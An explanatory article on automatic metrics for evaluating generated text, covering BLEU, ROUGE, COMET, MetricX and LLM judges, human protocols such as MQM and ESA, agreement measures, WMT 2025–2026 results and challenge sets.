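# Human judgement as the target of automatic text evaluation, and the limits of human evaluation at scale

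## What human judgement and automatic metrics measure

Automatic text evaluation uses a computer program, called an automatic metric, to score text that another program has produced, such as a translation, a summary or a chatbot's reply. In human evaluation, which is slower, people read the outputs and score them, compare them or mark their errors. Researchers usually decide how far to trust a metric by checking whether its scores agree with human judgements.

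A program can grade arithmetic without human judgement by comparing answers with a key, but most language tasks have no key. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) describes the set of correct translations of any sentence as "large and usually unknown". *BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) gives three human translations of one Chinese sentence, which end with the army having to "heed Party commands", "being under the command of the Party" and having to "heed the directions of the party". All three are acceptable. Summaries vary more, since two writers may keep different facts. According to *Neural Language Generation* (Gârbacea and Mei, 2020), a good summary should be brief, fluent and free of repetition, cover the document's most important content and follow logically from it. A writer can trade some of these qualities off against others. In dialogue,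 a reply can be grammatical and on topic but too generic to be worth reading. A competent reader can tell good outputs from bad ones in all these cases, and for a long time no program could.

IBM researchers introduced BLEU in 2002 because human evaluations took weeks or months while developers changed their systems daily. ROUGE applied word counting to summaries in 2004. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), whose yearly shared tasks compare systems and metrics with human scores, started in 2006, which is why so much of the evidence on metrics concerns translation. BERTScore, which compares a neural network's representations of meaning, and COMET, which researchers trained on human scores, followed around 2020. By 2023 other researchers were prompting large language models to judge text. In *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation*, Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues (2024)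 surveyed 110 conference papers from 2023 and found that BLEU and ROUGE were still the most used metrics. By their count, 94% of the papers used automatic metrics and 57% used human evaluation.

### Ways of asking people

The simplest form of human judgement is a single score. In Direct Assessment, WMT's official method from 2017, a rater reads a translation and scores it from 0 to 100. Freitag and colleagues also tried a scale from 0 to 6 with a description at every second step, where 6 means perfect meaning and grammar and 2 means that the text has lost significant parts of the source. Bilingual speakers can give such scores quickly and without special training. However, the score doesn't show the reason for it, and a 60 may be given to a clumsy sentence or to an elegant one with the wrong date. Raters also differ in what they mean by 60. WMT has therefore published standardised scores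 beside the raw ones, to adjust for each rater's scoring habits.

Pairwise preference avoids the problem of what a score of 60 means, because the rater sees two outputs for the same input and picks the better one. WMT used rankings of this general kind from 2008 to 2016, and Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between two chatbots, works this way. A preference does not measure absolute quality, since the winner may be the better of two bad texts. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) also points out that raters cannot compare every pair when there are many systems, and a system that happens to be compared only with strong ones will look worse than it is. Organisers then need a statistical model to correct for the uneven comparisons, and the final ranking consists of estimated abilities, which are harder to interpret than plain averages.

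Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) starts from the errors. A trained expert highlights each error in the output and gives it a category, such as accuracy, fluency, terminology or style, and a severity. Major errors are real mistakes of translation or grammar; minor ones are small imperfections. A formula then produces the score for the segment, which is the sentence or paragraph under review:

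MQM score = −5 × (number of major errors) − 1 × (number of minor errors)

A major error subtracts 5 points and a minor error subtracts 1, so one major and two minor errors give −7. The version that Freitag and colleagues designed counted up from 0 (perfect) to 25 (worst), with 0.1 for a minor punctuation error and 25 for a segment too garbled to analyse. They tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it best balanced a stable ranking of systems with the ability to tell systems apart. This is a reasonable way to set up a competition, but it does not show that a major error harms a reader five times as much as a minor one. They also dropped a "critical" severity level because what counts as critical often depends on context, so a wrong drug dose and a wrong adjective can both add 5 points.

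The sum also has a second weakness, which is that it depends on the length of the segment. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) give the example of a segment that contains two major errors and scores −10. If the source and its translation are each repeated once, the score falls to −20, although the translation is no worse. As a compromise, they propose Error Span Annotation (ESA), in which the rater marks each error as minor or major without categorizing it, then scores the whole segment from 0 to 100 with the marks still in view. In one of their examples, a German translation of "I've entered the burrata dimension" uses the verb for entering data. The rater marked this confusion twice because it affected both the main verb and its auxiliary. An MQM-style sum would count it twice, but the rater gave the segment a fairly mild score of 70. A gardening sentence in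 which chard had become lard, and collards cabbages, scored 17.

ESA doesn't record the type of error. *In the Blind*, a 2026 paper on building references, counts 561,481 error spans in the human evaluation that WMT released that year, and the error category field is empty for every one. To find out whether a system gets names or grammar wrong, someone has to classify the spans afterwards. The newest variant, the contrastive ESA of Zouhar and colleagues, shows the rater several translations of the same document on one screen. The rater marks and scores each one, which keeps the absolute scores and lets the rater compare translations. WMT (2026) chose contrastive ESA scores as the target for metrics to predict in that year's task.

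### Judged quality and usefulness

All of these protocols collect opinions about a text, but people want texts for a purpose. Gârbacea and Mei mention purposes for generated texts such as supporting decisions, conversation and making difficult documents accessible. A text's judged quality is what a rater thinks of it, whereas its usefulness is how well someone using it does what they needed it for.

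Some rating scales try to capture usefulness as well as quality. In contrastive ESA, a score of 85 or more means that a translation needs little or no proofreading, and a score between 45 and 60 means that it is "usable only after substantial revision". Raters are still guessing, since nobody does the revision and times it. To measure usefulness, people have to use the translation for a real task. Freitag and colleagues list several earlier attempts: reading comprehension tests on machine-translated text, professional translators correcting machine output, and a gap-filling test in which readers restore words deleted from a human translation, with the machine translation as a hint. Each method covers only one use, so a translation that lets a reader answer every comprehension question correctly may still be too poor to publish.

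Researchers have long worried about whether better scores bring better results for users. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviews 257 papers and calls this issue downstream validity. The problems it collects include metrics that poorly predicted performance in the final task and metrics that did not match what users needed. WMT's yearly tests cannot settle the question, because their target is human judgements of quality. A metric could pass them all without anyone having checked that its high-scoring translations helped a reader.

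### How metrics compute a score

The oldest family counts words. BLEU compares an output with one or more references, that is, human translations of the same source. For each length n, it takes the runs of n consecutive words in the output and computes the share that also occur in a reference; this share is the precision pₙ. A reference can lend each of its words only as often as it contains them. Without that limit the output "the the the the the the the" would score 7 out of 7 against "the cat is on the mat", and with it the score is 2 out of 7. Very short outputs can still reach high precision, so BLEU multiplies the result by a brevity penalty, BP:

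BLEU = BP × exp(w₁ log p₁ + w₂ log p₂ + … + w_N log p_N)

BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

Here c is the length of the output, r the length of the reference (the closest one, if there are several), and the weights w add up to 1. Papineni and colleagues used runs of up to four words with equal weights. With one- and two-word runs only, the formula reduces to BP times the square root of p₁ × p₂, which is easy to work by hand. Take "the cat sat on the mat" as the reference:

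| Output | One-word matches | Two-word matches | BP | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the mat sat on the cat | 6 of 6 | 4 of 5 | 1 | √(6/6 × 4/5) ≈ 0.89 |
| a cat was sitting on the rug | 3 of 7 | 1 of 6 | 1 | √(3/7 × 1/6) ≈ 0.27 |

The output that puts the mat on the cat scores more than three times as high as a fair paraphrase. When BLEU counts runs of up to four words, both outputs score zero because neither shares a four-word run with the reference. Papineni and colleagues knew that BLEU would score single sentences badly. They claimed that it needs to match human judgement only on average over a whole test set, where they expected such accidents to affect all systems alike. A BLEU score is also not a percentage of correctness. A human translator scored 0.3468 on their test set against four references and 0.2571 against two.

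ROUGE, in its original form, computes how much of a reference summary's wording appears in the output, which is the reverse of BLEU's calculation. chrF matches runs of characters, so "translated" gets most of the credit for matching "translate", whereas BLEU gives no credit because the words differ.

BERTScore compares words by similarity of meaning instead of requiring exact matches. A pre-trained language model converts each word, in its context, into a list of numbers called an embedding, and words with related uses tend to get similar embeddings. BERTScore pairs the words of the output with the most similar words of the reference and computes precision and recall from the similarities. An output that has "rug" where the reference has "mat" can therefore get partial credit.

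Trained metrics learn from past human scores. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes two of them. COMET-22 takes the source, the output and a reference, and was trained mainly on Direct Assessment scores from earlier WMT campaigns. MetricX-25 builds on a language model with 12 billion parameters and was trained on both Direct Assessment and MQM scores. Since the two protocols produce different scores for the same text, each training example is labelled with its protocol. A trained metric estimates the scores raters would give under a particular protocol, and it can learn their habits as well as their insight. Some trained metrics, such as COMETKiwi, compare the output with the source alone, without a reference.

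An LLM judge is a large language model given a text and instructions for judging it. The instructions tend to copy the human protocols. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) had models list major and minor errors, as in MQM. The organisers of WMT's 2025 task gave twelve general-purpose models a prompt based on ESA. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) used pairwise judging, with a prompt that tells the model to ignore the candidates' labels, order and length. Dhar and colleagues list position and wordiness among the known biases of LLM judges. Teams also use these judges when no human scores exist yet. *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026* (2026) reported an LLM judge's scores on a scale of 1 to 5 because WMT had not yet released its human evaluation.

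References are becoming less purely human. WMT told participants in its 2026 metrics task that any references would be machine translations that people had corrected or that an automatic procedure had selected and reviewed. A high score from a metric that compares text with such a reference may therefore partly reflect closeness to a machine's style.

### Validity and meta-evaluation

A score is valid to the degree that it measures the quality people take it to measure. BLEU counts matching words accurately, but that count may not measure translation quality. Meta-evaluation tests a metric's validity, usually by comparing it with human scores. Researchers collect outputs from many systems, have people score them, run the metric on the same outputs and compute how well the two sets of scores agree. Researchers who only use a metric seldom discuss its validity. In the survey by Schmidtová and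 colleagues, 77% of the recorded uses of a metric came with no reason for choosing it, and only five uses were justified by agreement with human judgement.

System-level agreement measures how often a metric and human raters agree on which of two systems is better overall. Researchers average each system's scores and count the pairs of systems that the metric and the raters put in the same order. The comparison of protocols by Kocmi and colleagues included 13 sets of translations, which make 78 pairs, so each reversed pair lowered the result by 1.28 percentage points. WMT now uses a refinement called soft pairwise accuracy, which also takes into account how certain each ordering is. A metric is marked down if its scores clearly separate two systems that the human scores cannot.

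Agreement at the segment level concerns individual outputs. WMT's current measure takes different translations of the same source segment and counts how often the metric orders them as the raters did, including ties. This is a harder test than system-level agreement because errors on different segments cannot cancel out. If a metric scores half of a system's segments ten points too high and the other half ten points too low, its average for the system is right but its score for every segment is wrong. Such a metric could help a developer choose between two systems but would be useless for deciding which translation to send back for correction. The two levels also gave different results at WMT in 2025, where LLM judges led at the system level but, as Lavie and colleagues report, fell behind chrF at the segment level.

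One assumption behind using a metric in place of people is that the metric agrees with human judges on the systems and texts at hand, as well as on those in past tests. A metric's own output can reveal little about whether this is true, as an LLM judge called FACET showed in WMT's 2026 task. FACET gave machine translations that people had corrected an average rank of 1.3, near the very top, while translations that people had written from scratch averaged 13.3. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) offers two explanations. The judge may have rewarded polish, or it may have been more lenient towards wording close to the source, which corrected machine translation tends to keep, and marked down the freer choices of human translators. Its developers concede that only human judgements can determine which explanation is right.

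The other assumption is that the judges are right. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) takes this for granted when it calls human evaluation "more reliable" than its automatic ranking and says that the human ranking will replace the automatic one. But human rankings can depend on who the judges are. When Freitag and colleagues had professional translators mark errors in outputs that WMT's crowd workers and researchers had already scored, the ranking of systems changed substantially, and most automatic metrics agreed with the professionals better than WMT's own human scores did. A metric that matched those earlier scores perfectly would have reproduced their mistakes and still received a perfect score in a meta-evaluation that used them as its standard.

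## Studies that correlate metrics with human scores

A meta-evaluation compares a metric's scores with human scores and summarizes their agreement as a single number. Researchers use several formulas to calculate this number, and a metric can look nearly perfect under one and poor under another.

### Measures of agreement

Pearson correlation, written r, measures how close the points come to a straight line on a plot of metric scores against human scores. If system i has the human score xᵢ and the metric score yᵢ, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all systems, then

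r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

The Pearson correlation between metric and human scores lies between −1 and 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. Systems far from the average scores affect it most, so one extreme system can outweigh all the others. Suppose four good translation systems have human scores of 80, 81, 82 and 83, and a metric scores them 0.61, 0.60, 0.61 and 0.60. The correlation is −0.45, and a developer who used the metric to choose between them would do worse than by guessing. Adding a broken fifth system, with a human score of 40 and a metric score of 0.30, raises the correlation above 0.99, even though the metric still ranks the four good systems just as badly.

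Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) showed in *Tangled up in BLEU* that outlying systems strongly affected the correlations between metrics and human scores in machine translation, and often led researchers to place too much confidence in a metric.

One remedy is to use the order of the systems instead of their scores. Spearman correlation applies Pearson's formula to ranks. Pairwise accuracy counts only the pairs of systems that the metric and the raters put in the same order. In the invented example, the three measures come out as follows:

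| Measure | Four good systems | With the broken system |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | −0.45 | above 0.99 |
| Spearman correlation | −0.45 | 0.32 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 1 of 6 pairs | 5 of 10 pairs |

Correlating ranks reduces the outlier's influence but doesn't remove it. The outlier, a broken system, adds four pairs that almost any metric would order correctly, so a test with many bad systems still overstates how well the metrics agree with human scores.

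Pairwise accuracy also has a weakness of its own, because it penalises a metric as heavily for reversing two nearly equal systems as for reversing a good one and a bad one. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024) proposed a softer version in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics via Soft Pairwise Accuracy*. Their method runs a statistical test on each pair of systems, A and B, once with the human scores and once with the metric's. The test yields a p-value, which here is near 0 if the scores clearly favour A, near 1 if they clearly favour B, and near 0.5 if they cannot separate the two. Soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) is then

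SPA = average over all pairs of (1 − |p_human − p_metric|)

Under soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), a pair of systems scores 0.90 if p is 0.45 for the raters and 0.55 for the metric. The raters' and the metric's scores nominally favour different systems, but neither set really separates them. If p is 0.01 for the raters and 0.45 for the metric, the pair scores only 0.56, although system A is ahead in both sets. Lavie and colleagues applied SPA and ordinary pairwise accuracy to the same WMT data from 2025. Each metric got almost the same score under both measures, but SPA sorted the metrics into 20 statistically distinct groups, compared with only 10 for pairwise accuracy.

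Ties make it difficult to compare metrics with raters at the segment level, since a rater may well give two translations of the same sentence the same score. WMT's 2025 measure sorts every pair of translations of a segment into one of five groups: the metric and the rater agree on the order (C), they disagree on the order (D), only the rater ties the two (T_human), only the metric ties them (T_metric), or both tie them (T_both).

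accuracy = (C + T_both) / (C + D + T_human + T_metric + T_both)

Many metrics produce long decimals and almost never tie, so this formula would count them wrong on nearly every pair that the rater tied. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) addresses this with tie calibration, which treats two metric scores as equal if they differ by no more than a set tolerance. Suppose three translations have human scores of 90, 90 and 60 and metric scores of 0.83, 0.82 and 0.70. Without a tolerance, the metric gets two of the three pairs right, because it separates the two translations that the rater tied. With a tolerance of 0.02, it gets all three. The procedure picks the tolerance that gives the metric its highest accuracy on the test data. Calibration cannot break ties, so it does not help when a metric gives the same score to two translations that the rater scored differently.

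### Findings from 2017 to 2022

For more than a decade after BLEU appeared, most of the evidence for it came from translation, and researchers in other fields used it with little checking. *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (Novikova, Dušek and colleagues, 2017) compared 21 automatic metrics, some based on word overlap and others on grammar and readability, with human ratings. The rated sentences came from three systems that turn structured facts, such as a restaurant's price range and location, into text, run on three datasets about restaurants and hotels. Crowd workers rated each sentence for informativeness, naturalness and overall quality. All of the metrics correlated only weakly with the ratings of individual sentences, and their performance varied with the dataset and the system. They were more reliable for whole systems, and they could help developers find cases where a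 system did badly.

In *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*, Reiter (2018) collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluations from 34 papers. He concluded that the evidence supported using BLEU for diagnosis during the development of translation systems, as its inventors had proposed. The evidence did not support using it outside translation, to judge individual texts, or to test a scientific hypothesis, all of which researchers were doing at the time.

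Reviews of this kind are limited to the systems and raters used in the original papers. Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021), then mostly at Microsoft, had a much larger collection of their own, with 2.3 million human judgements of sentences from 4,380 translation systems. *To Ship or Not to Ship* used it to test how often metrics agreed with human raters about which of two systems was better, the question a company faces before a release. Over 3,344 pairs of systems, COMET agreed with the raters 83.4% of the time and BLEU 74.6%, so a team relying on BLEU alone would have picked the system that raters liked less about a quarter of the time. The paper argued that reliance on BLEU had held back better models and led to bad deployment decisions.

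*The Glass Ceiling of Automatic Evaluation in Natural Language Generation*, by Colombo, Peyrard and colleagues (2022), gives a reason to doubt that metrics are steadily getting closer to human judgement. They treated each metric, and each kind of human rating, as a way of ranking systems, and measured how similar the rankings were. The rankings from automatic metrics, old and new, were much more similar to each other than to those from people. Combining metrics helped little because they tended to make the same choices. One kind of human rating, such as readability, predicted another, such as faithfulness to the content, better than all the automatic metrics together predicted either. This is odd because researchers usually design those human scales to measure separate things. One possible reason is that raters form a general impression that influences their scores on every scale. If so,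 part of what metrics fail to predict is this habit of the raters.

### WMT's tests in 2025 and 2026

By 2024, trained metrics such as MetricX and COMET had led WMT's rankings for several years, but the order changed in the 2025 test. That test covered 16 language pairs, up from three the year before, with outputs from around 20 translation systems in each. Lavie and colleagues also selected source texts that an automatic estimator rated as difficult. The table gives average agreement with the human scores over the 14 language pairs that had references, measured by SPA at the system level and tie-calibrated accuracy at the segment level.

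| Metric | How it works | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge, no reference | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | LLM judge built on OpenAI's o3, with reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | LLM judge, no reference | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | compares embeddings with the reference | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | compares characters with the reference | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BERTScore | compares embeddings with the reference | 0.770 | 0.553 |
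| BLEU | compares words with the reference | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25 | trained on human scores | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| COMET-22 | trained on human scores, with reference | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Sentinel-cand | trained, reads only the translation | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| Sentinel-src | trained, reads only the source | 0.509 | 0.193 |

LLM judges ranked highest at the system level, while YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore ranked highest at the segment level, even though chrF is a 2015 formula that involves no training. GPT-4.1 scored slightly below Sentinel-cand, a control metric that is not given the source text and so cannot measure accuracy. The organisers call the result surprising and suggest that harder texts, paragraph-length segments, fewer segments and a wider range of languages may all have contributed. The leading segment-level scores are also close, with YiSi-1 and COMET-22 only 0.019 apart.

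The way the measure treats ties may explain part of the LLM judges' low scores. Sentinel-src always gives every translation of a segment the same score, so it is right only when the rater also tied them, and its score of 0.193 means that raters tied about a fifth of the pairs. A judge that gives most good translations the same round number will get many of the other four-fifths wrong, and calibration cannot fix this. Its averages over hundreds of segments can still rank the systems well. This explanation would fit Claude 4's two figures, 0.833 and 0.352, but Lavie and colleagues leave the question open.

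Two raters scored most of the translations, but the second set of scores arrived too late for the full analysis, so most of the results use a single rater's scores as the standard. That is less human evidence than the number of decimals in the results suggests. The organisers did use the second rater in one test, where they treated that person as another metric and measured how well each detected catastrophic translations, defined as those the first rater had scored below 10 out of 100. Many of these were in the wrong language, dialect or script, such as Serbian in Latin letters where the task required Cyrillic. The figures below are F1 scores, which combine the share of catastrophic translations that a rater or metric flags with the share of its flags that are correct.

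| Translation from English into | Second human rater | Best automatic metric |
|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 98% | 84% |
| Serbian | 86% | 74% |
| Bhojpuri | 78% | 67% |
| Icelandic | 46% | 54% |
| Estonian | 24% | 23% |
| Russian | 13% | 16% |

People clearly did better than the metrics in the three languages where the main problem was the wrong language, dialect or script. Even the 84% for Arabic is less impressive than it looks, because Sentinel-src reached 76% there without reading the translation. In the other three languages, the second rater led the best metric by at most one point and often disagreed with the first rater about which translations were catastrophic. A metric's 16% is hard to interpret when agreement between two people is 13%.

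Lavie and colleagues also worked out how far apart two systems' metric scores must be before human raters are likely to find a significant difference too. For BLEU, a difference of 3.0 points gives 80% confidence that raters would find one, while 0.87 points is enough for 80% confidence that the BLEU difference is itself statistically significant. For GPT-4.1's scores, the two thresholds are 6.1 and 1.5. A gain of one BLEU point can therefore be statistically significant even though raters may well fail to confirm it. Lavie and colleagues warn against using these thresholds to justify skipping significance tests or human evaluation.

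In the same data, the older metrics depended heavily on good references. WMT's raters scored the human references along with the systems' translations. The reference clearly ranked first in one group of language pairs, but only around the middle in English–Russian, English–Chinese and Czech–German. chrF's system-level agreement with raters was 0.152 lower in the second group than in the first, and YiSi-1's was 0.163 lower. GPT-4.1's was only 0.030 lower, and several smaller LLM judges that work without references agreed with raters more in the second group. When the reference is mediocre, a metric that rewards similarity to it will give lower scores to translations that are better than the reference.

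For 2026 the organisers switched to contrastive ESA scores and to the machine-based references described earlier. WMT listed 21 language pairs and asked teams that could not cover them all to give priority to eight, among them English to Northern Sámi. The results appeared that October in *Findings of the WMT26 Shared Task on Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Systems*, whose subtitle is "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators". Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hy-MT3*, a report on Tencent's translation models, reprint ten rows of its results for the eight priority pairs, including these:

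| Metric | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (LLM judge) | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (LLM judge) | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| chrF | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| COMET-22 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| BERTScore | 0.858 | 0.496 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | 0.724 | 0.426 |

The best LLM judges now led at both levels. However, the segment figures are not comparable with those of 2025, because WMT had replaced tie-calibrated accuracy with pairwise difference Pearson. This measure correlates the gap between two translations' metric scores with the gap between their human scores, and WMT computed it on translations that a rater had seen on the same screen. A judge therefore loses little by giving equal scores to translations that the rater scored 85 and 84. The LLM judges' recovery is consistent with ties having held them back in 2025, but better models or the new references could explain it equally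 well.

The rise in system-level figures does not prove progress either. The best LLM judge rose from 0.849 to 0.924, but chrF, whose formula did not change, also rose from 0.789 to 0.890. The test must have become easier for metrics in some way. The best judge's lead over chrF within each year can be compared, and it shrank from 0.060 to 0.034.

In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues prompted open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters to score translations, mark the errors and write corrections in a single pass. At the system level, the models' scores correlated more strongly with human judgements than those of traditional neural metrics and fine-tuned models did. An organisation that cannot send confidential documents to an outside company could run such a model on its own machines. But a model can rank translation systems as people do and yet mark individual errors wrongly.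 In WMT's 2025 test, automatic systems still fell well short of people at locating errors.

### LLM judges outside translation

For chatbots, the case for LLM judges started with *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). The team wrote 80 two-turn questions, collected answers from six models and had people with relevant expertise choose between pairs of answers. Without ties, GPT-4 agreed with these people on 85% of votes, while two people agreed with each other on 81%. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. The paper also documented the position and length biases mentioned earlier.

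This result, based on 80 questions in English, could not justify using LLM judges in general, though many developers took it as permission to do so. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2025) tested LLM judges more widely. It introduced JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 existing datasets with human annotations, and ran 11 language models on it. The models reproduced human judgements reliably on some tasks and poorly on others, depending on the property being judged, whether the human judges were experts, and whether a person or a model had written the text. The paper recommends validating a judge against human judgements for each new task before using it. The models it tested are now old, so their scores are little guide to how current judges perform. The advice still applies, because a developer cannot tell from an overall average which task a given judge will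 fail at.

Languages other than English have had less attention. *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which LLM judges got the same instructions as the human annotators and scored outputs from 1 to 7. The judges gave open-ended writing in 10 languages separate scores for instruction following, naturalness and coherence. They scored summaries of product and restaurant reviews in 14 languages for faithfulness, coverage, naturalness and coherence. Separate scores are useful because a judge could agree with people about how natural a summary sounds but miss a complaint that was not in the reviews. The organisers list the reliability of evaluation among the remaining problems.

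Even on a single task, an overall figure can mislead. *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when human raters disagree on many of the items. In a hypothetical set of 100 answers labelled good or bad, raters are evenly split on 80 and all agree on the other 20. Two raters will then agree on about 60 answers, half of the split ones and all of the clear ones. A judge that guesses on the split answers and gets 70% of the clear ones right will agree with a rater on about 54, which looks almost human. If there are instead 20 split answers and 80 clear ones, two raters will agree on about 90 and the same judge will agree with a rater on about 66. The judge gets 30% of the clear answers wrong in both cases, but the overall figure makes this much easier to see in the second.

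Elangovan and colleagues found in real data that where human labels varied a lot, LLM judges appeared to agree with the majority label at least as well as people agreed with each other. As the share of items with consistent human labels grew, the judges' agreement with the majority label fell well below the agreement among people. The researchers recommend reporting results separately for items on which raters agree and items on which they don't. For questions of taste, where disagreement is legitimate, they compare the whole distribution of human labels with the judge's instead of using only the majority label.

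### Deciding whether a judge can replace a rater

A correlation of 0.7 does not tell a researcher whether to dismiss the annotators. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns that decision into a statistical test. It needs at least three human raters who have labelled the same modest sample of items, and it works as follows:

1. Set one rater aside and keep the others as the standard.
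2. For each item, measure how closely the LLM judge matches the remaining raters, and how closely the rater who was set aside matches them.
3. Compute the share of items on which the judge comes at least as close as the person, and the share on which the person comes at least as close as the judge. An item on which they come equally close counts towards both shares.
4. Test whether the judge's share is greater than the person's share minus a margin, ε. The margin allows for the judge being cheaper and faster. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 if the raters are experts and 0.1 if they are crowd workers.
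5. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose the judge's share is 0.72, the person's is 0.80 and ε is 0.15. The judge's share must exceed 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65, so the judge wins this comparison if the sample is large enough for the result to be statistically significant. Calderon and colleagues applied the test to six models on ten datasets, some of which included images. Some models passed on some datasets, closed models did better than open ones, and the wording of the prompt affected the results.

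The test shows more clearly than correlation whether a judge can replace human raters, and it requires researchers to state how much quality they would give up to save money. However, it is easier to pass when the raters are careless, because they agree poorly with each other and a mediocre judge can beat them. The margin also allows a judge to pass while being somewhat worse than the people it replaces, which matters more in medicine than in sorting product reviews.

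*Hy-MT3* shows how much a comparison between a metric and humans depends on the raters. Tencent's team had ten annotators with degrees in English score 651 translations between Chinese and English, then ran its own LLM judge, TransRubric, ten times on each. English experts revised the annotators' scores, and the average of the revised scores served as the standard. TransRubric agreed with this standard about which of two translations was better in 59.9% of pairs. The annotators averaged 54.7%, and only three of the ten beat TransRubric, even though the standard was built from their own scores. This is a respectable result for TransRubric, but the typical annotator disagreed with the standard on nearly half the pairs, so matching such raters is a low bar.

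The team also reports that TransRubric's scores varied by 3.3 points on average, against 15.6 for the annotators, and concludes that the judge is far more consistent. But the two figures measure different things, since the first comes from repeated runs of the same judge and the second from ten different people. Low variation also doesn't show that scores are accurate, because a program that scored every translation 50 would have a variation of zero.

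### What correlation cannot show

A high correlation does not show why a metric agrees with people. The Sentinel metrics in WMT's 2025 test are designed to demonstrate this. Sentinel-cand reads only the translation, so it cannot detect when a fluent sentence means the opposite of the source. It still reached 0.572 at the system level, where guessing scores about 0.5, and at the segment level it beat several LLM judges that could read the source. It presumably relied on fluency or other traits that good translations tend to share. A metric that reads the source could use the same shortcuts and correlate just as well. Researchers can test for this by changing a text's meaning and checking whether the score changes, as the designers of challenge sets do.

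A metric that agreed with human scores on past systems may not agree with them on new ones. WMT's organisers use automatic metrics to choose which systems go forward to human evaluation. In 2025 this filtering did not catch systems that wrote Arabic in the wrong variety or Serbian in the wrong script, and people discovered the problem afterwards. The metrics had previously been compared with human scores on systems that rarely made this kind of mistake. Lavie and colleagues add that trained metrics do worse in domains outside their training data, and tend to score translations into less common languages lower because that data contained worse translations in those languages.

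A metric's correlation with human scores can also weaken when developers train their systems towards it. When Lavie and colleagues removed the translation systems that might have been tuned in this way, COMET-22's system-level agreement with raters rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while GPT-4.1's barely changed. COMET-22 had therefore been less reliable on the systems that might have been tuned towards it. The organisers advise developers not to compare versions of a system by any metric used in its training.

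## Experiments that test a metric by changing the text or optimising for it

Researchers can test whether a metric measures accuracy or merely fluency by changing a text in a known way and checking whether the score changes as it should. Correlation with human judgements can't show this. Researchers can also produce texts that score as highly as possible on the metric, then ask people whether those texts are any better. This second test is realistic because developers routinely use metrics to choose and train their systems.

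### Changing the text

A challenge set contains texts that its designers built to expose a particular weakness in a metric. The designers often need no human scores, because they know how the quality of two versions should compare. For example, adding three irrelevant sentences to a good translation makes it worse. WMT invites research teams to submit such sets, has metric developers score them, and returns the scores for analysis. Lavie and colleagues summarise four sets from 2025.

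CoDrift has 3,326 items in three language pairs. Each translation starts faithfully and then drifts into fluent text unrelated to the source. A language model wrote the continuations, and the designers varied their length and how close they stayed to the topic. COMETKiwi, MetricX and other metrics often gave these translations high scores.

MetricX's developers had tried to prevent this kind of failure. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes adding artificial bad translations to the training data, including fluent text unrelated to the source. MetricX-24 had the same kind of training, but it apparently wasn't enough for translations that are only partly unrelated to the source.

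GAMBIT+ tests translation metrics for gender bias. Its source texts, in English, Turkish and Finnish, mention an occupation without giving the person's gender. Each text has a masculine and a feminine translation into a language with grammatical gender, and the two differ only in gender. For example, a sentence about a doctor would have one Spanish version with "el doctor" and one with "la doctora". The two should get nearly equal scores, but every metric in the analysis showed a statistically significant difference. With more than 8,500 source texts per language pair, even a trivial difference can be significant, so the size of the gap matters more than its significance. The average normalised gap was over 100% for UvA-MT's metric and over 70% for rankedCOMET, but below 4% for the Polycand metrics. Most metrics scored masculine versions higher overall, though the pattern often reversed for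 nurses, midwives and cleaners. A developer who used one of the more biased metrics to choose between candidate translations would build the same stereotypes into the output.

The other two sets cover languages and kinds of text that are rare in metrics' training data. SSA-MTE compares metrics with almost 13,000 human scores for 11 language pairs involving African languages. Most metrics had a Spearman correlation below 0.4, and for Portuguese to Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique, correlations fell to about 0.1. chrF did about as well as MetricX-25, the strongest trained metric submitted. MSLC25 includes empty outputs, text in the wrong language and mixtures of languages, and some metrics gave the empty outputs unexpected scores.

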